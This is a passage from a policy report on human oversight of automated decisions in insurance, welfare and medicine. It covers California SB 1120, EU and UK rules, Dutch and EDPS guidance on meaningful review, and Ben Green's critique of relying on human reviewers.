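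California went further with SB 1120, in force since January 2025, which bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed professional may make that decision. The software must consider the patient's own clinical history and may not rely solely on data about groups. Because federal law largely displaces state rules for private Medicare plans, the California law would not have protected naviHealth's patients.

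Software can still approve care by itself under both sets of rules. The rules restrict which way the software can decide, instead of which way staff can. This suits insurance fairly well, since a wrong approval mainly costs money, while a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health.

| Rule | Override of one case | Stop for the whole system | Stop for part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, supplier's duties | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
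| AI Act, user's duties | Overseers need authority | Must suspend use if it may be dangerous | Only for cases the instructions exclude |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, when the affected person can ask for it | No | No power for staff, but a ban on fully automated decisions outside the exceptions |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Yes, if the affected person asks | No | No power for staff, but limits on decisions using sensitive data |
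| Federal Medicare rules | A professional reviews medical refusals | No | No power for staff, but software can't refuse care alone on medical grounds |
| California, SB 1120 | A professional decides medical refusals | No | No power for staff, but software can't deny, delay or change care on medical grounds |

### What makes a review real?

Most of these rules depend on a person doing more than clicking "approve". The most detailed official advice on this is probably Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document. The authority published a final version in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises that version in similar terms.

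Reviewers need authority that works in practice. In one of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' examples, monitoring software flags an employee as underperforming, and the manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person. The manager is free to disagree but has never learned how to correct the record. The document also describes staff training at Poland's employment offices, where a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

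Review time is harder to regulate because the right amount depends on the decision, so the authority sets no minimum. But simple arithmetic can show when a workload is impossible. A nurse who must approve 200 triage results in a six-hour shift has 108 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. That might be enough to spot an obvious mistake, but not to phone a patient.

A reviewer also needs information the software lacks, or at least the freedom to look for it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes software that treats a very large amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma. Another system draws the wrong conclusion from an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to consider such circumstances.

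Adding explanations to software's recommendations can make people's decisions worse. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their choices got worse when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations.

Competent reviewers know how the system reaches its results, how often it is wrong and where it tends to fail. In medicine, one person may not be able to master both the illness and the algorithm, so the Dutch authority suggests a team. The EDPS recommends showing staff real examples of the system's failures during training, because research has found this can reduce automation bias.

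The EDPS adds that reviewers must want to achieve the review's purpose. It cites a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from AI. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. A bank could give its reviewers plenty of time and authority and still get unfair decisions if those decisions are profitable.

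To test whether review works, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests planting wrong results and counting how many the reviewers catch. The EDPS describes how airport security already does this by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the test must also include results known to be right. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. Because small tests are this imprecise, an office will usually have to pool the results of several reviewers.

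### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that staff may depart from the software's advice, and some demand that human involvement be meaningful. All assume that people can find and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that most of the research suggests they can't do this reliably.

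The second part of the argument is that ineffective oversight is worse than none. A government may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, on the assumption that a person will catch the errors. When an error harms someone, the agency and the supplier can avoid responsibility by blaming the employee who approved the decision.

The evidence on whether people can oversee algorithms well is more mixed than Green suggests. Hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many scores that were wrongly low, and people who were better than the software at a task usually improved its results. But most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode, so Green is still right that lawmakers can't assume oversight will work well.

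The claim about blame is plausible but harder to measure, since nobody knows which systems a government would have rejected without the promise of oversight. The EDPS also warns against using overseers as scapegoats. It describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. The suppliers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the recommendations.

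### Proof before adoption

Green would let an agency use an algorithm with human oversight, but the agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It would also need evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

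Before public bodies first use most of the high-risk systems listed in the AI Act, they must assess the effects on fundamental rights, describe their oversight measures and notify a regulator. But they don't have to wait for approval or show that the oversight works.

Green's test would have exposed some of the problems described in earlier sections. Australia's government would have had to produce evidence that its aged care algorithm worked well enough to justify removing human discretion, a question outside the scope of the review it commissioned. Agencies would also have to compare how well people alone, software alone and the two together perform before staff came to depend on the software.

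A strict version could produce odd results, however. Suppose that in a trial with 1,000 patients, the clinic's nurses get 60 wrong alone, the software gets 50 wrong alone, and the nurses get 55 wrong with the software's advice. The advice helps the nurses, but the oversight has arguably failed because it leads to five more errors than the software makes alone. If the clinic then rejects the software, it returns to having nurses decide alone, which produced the most errors. It would do better to change the review, perhaps by having nurses look only at the kinds of cases where they do well, and then test again.

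A trial's results also go out of date as suppliers update software and experienced staff leave, so approval would need an expiry date or regular retesting. Public approval is another problem, because few people can judge a statistical study and those most affected may be a small minority.

### Exceptions and the right to a hearing

Even a convincing trial can't cover every exception. A system may perform very well overall and still fail a person whose address is protected, because such cases are too rare to affect the average. Someone reviewing the individual case can catch the mistake. Green accepts part of this argument, citing the philosopher Reuben Binns's view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. But Green also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision.

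A hearing may also matter to people who lose. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want to explain their situation to a person who can respond to it, even if the answer stays the same. An assessment based only on accuracy would miss this value, which exists only if the reviewer is free to change the result.

Much of the research behind Green's argument is about people who routinely review results. Review at the affected person's request may work better, because that person often brings new facts. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly. If staff check every refusal and reverse 60% of the wrong ones, then by the earlier formula they must reverse less than about 3% of the right ones for the review to do more good than harm. Now suppose 40 applicants object, 15 of whom were wrongly refused. If staff review only those 40 refusals and again reverse 60% of the wrong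 ones, they can reverse up to 36% of the right ones before the review does more harm than good.

But the other 35 wrongly refused applicants never objected, perhaps because they were ill or didn't know they could, so review on request does nothing for them. If most of them belong to a group that the software handles badly, a test before adoption could have identified that group, and the office could have left its members' applications to a person from the start.
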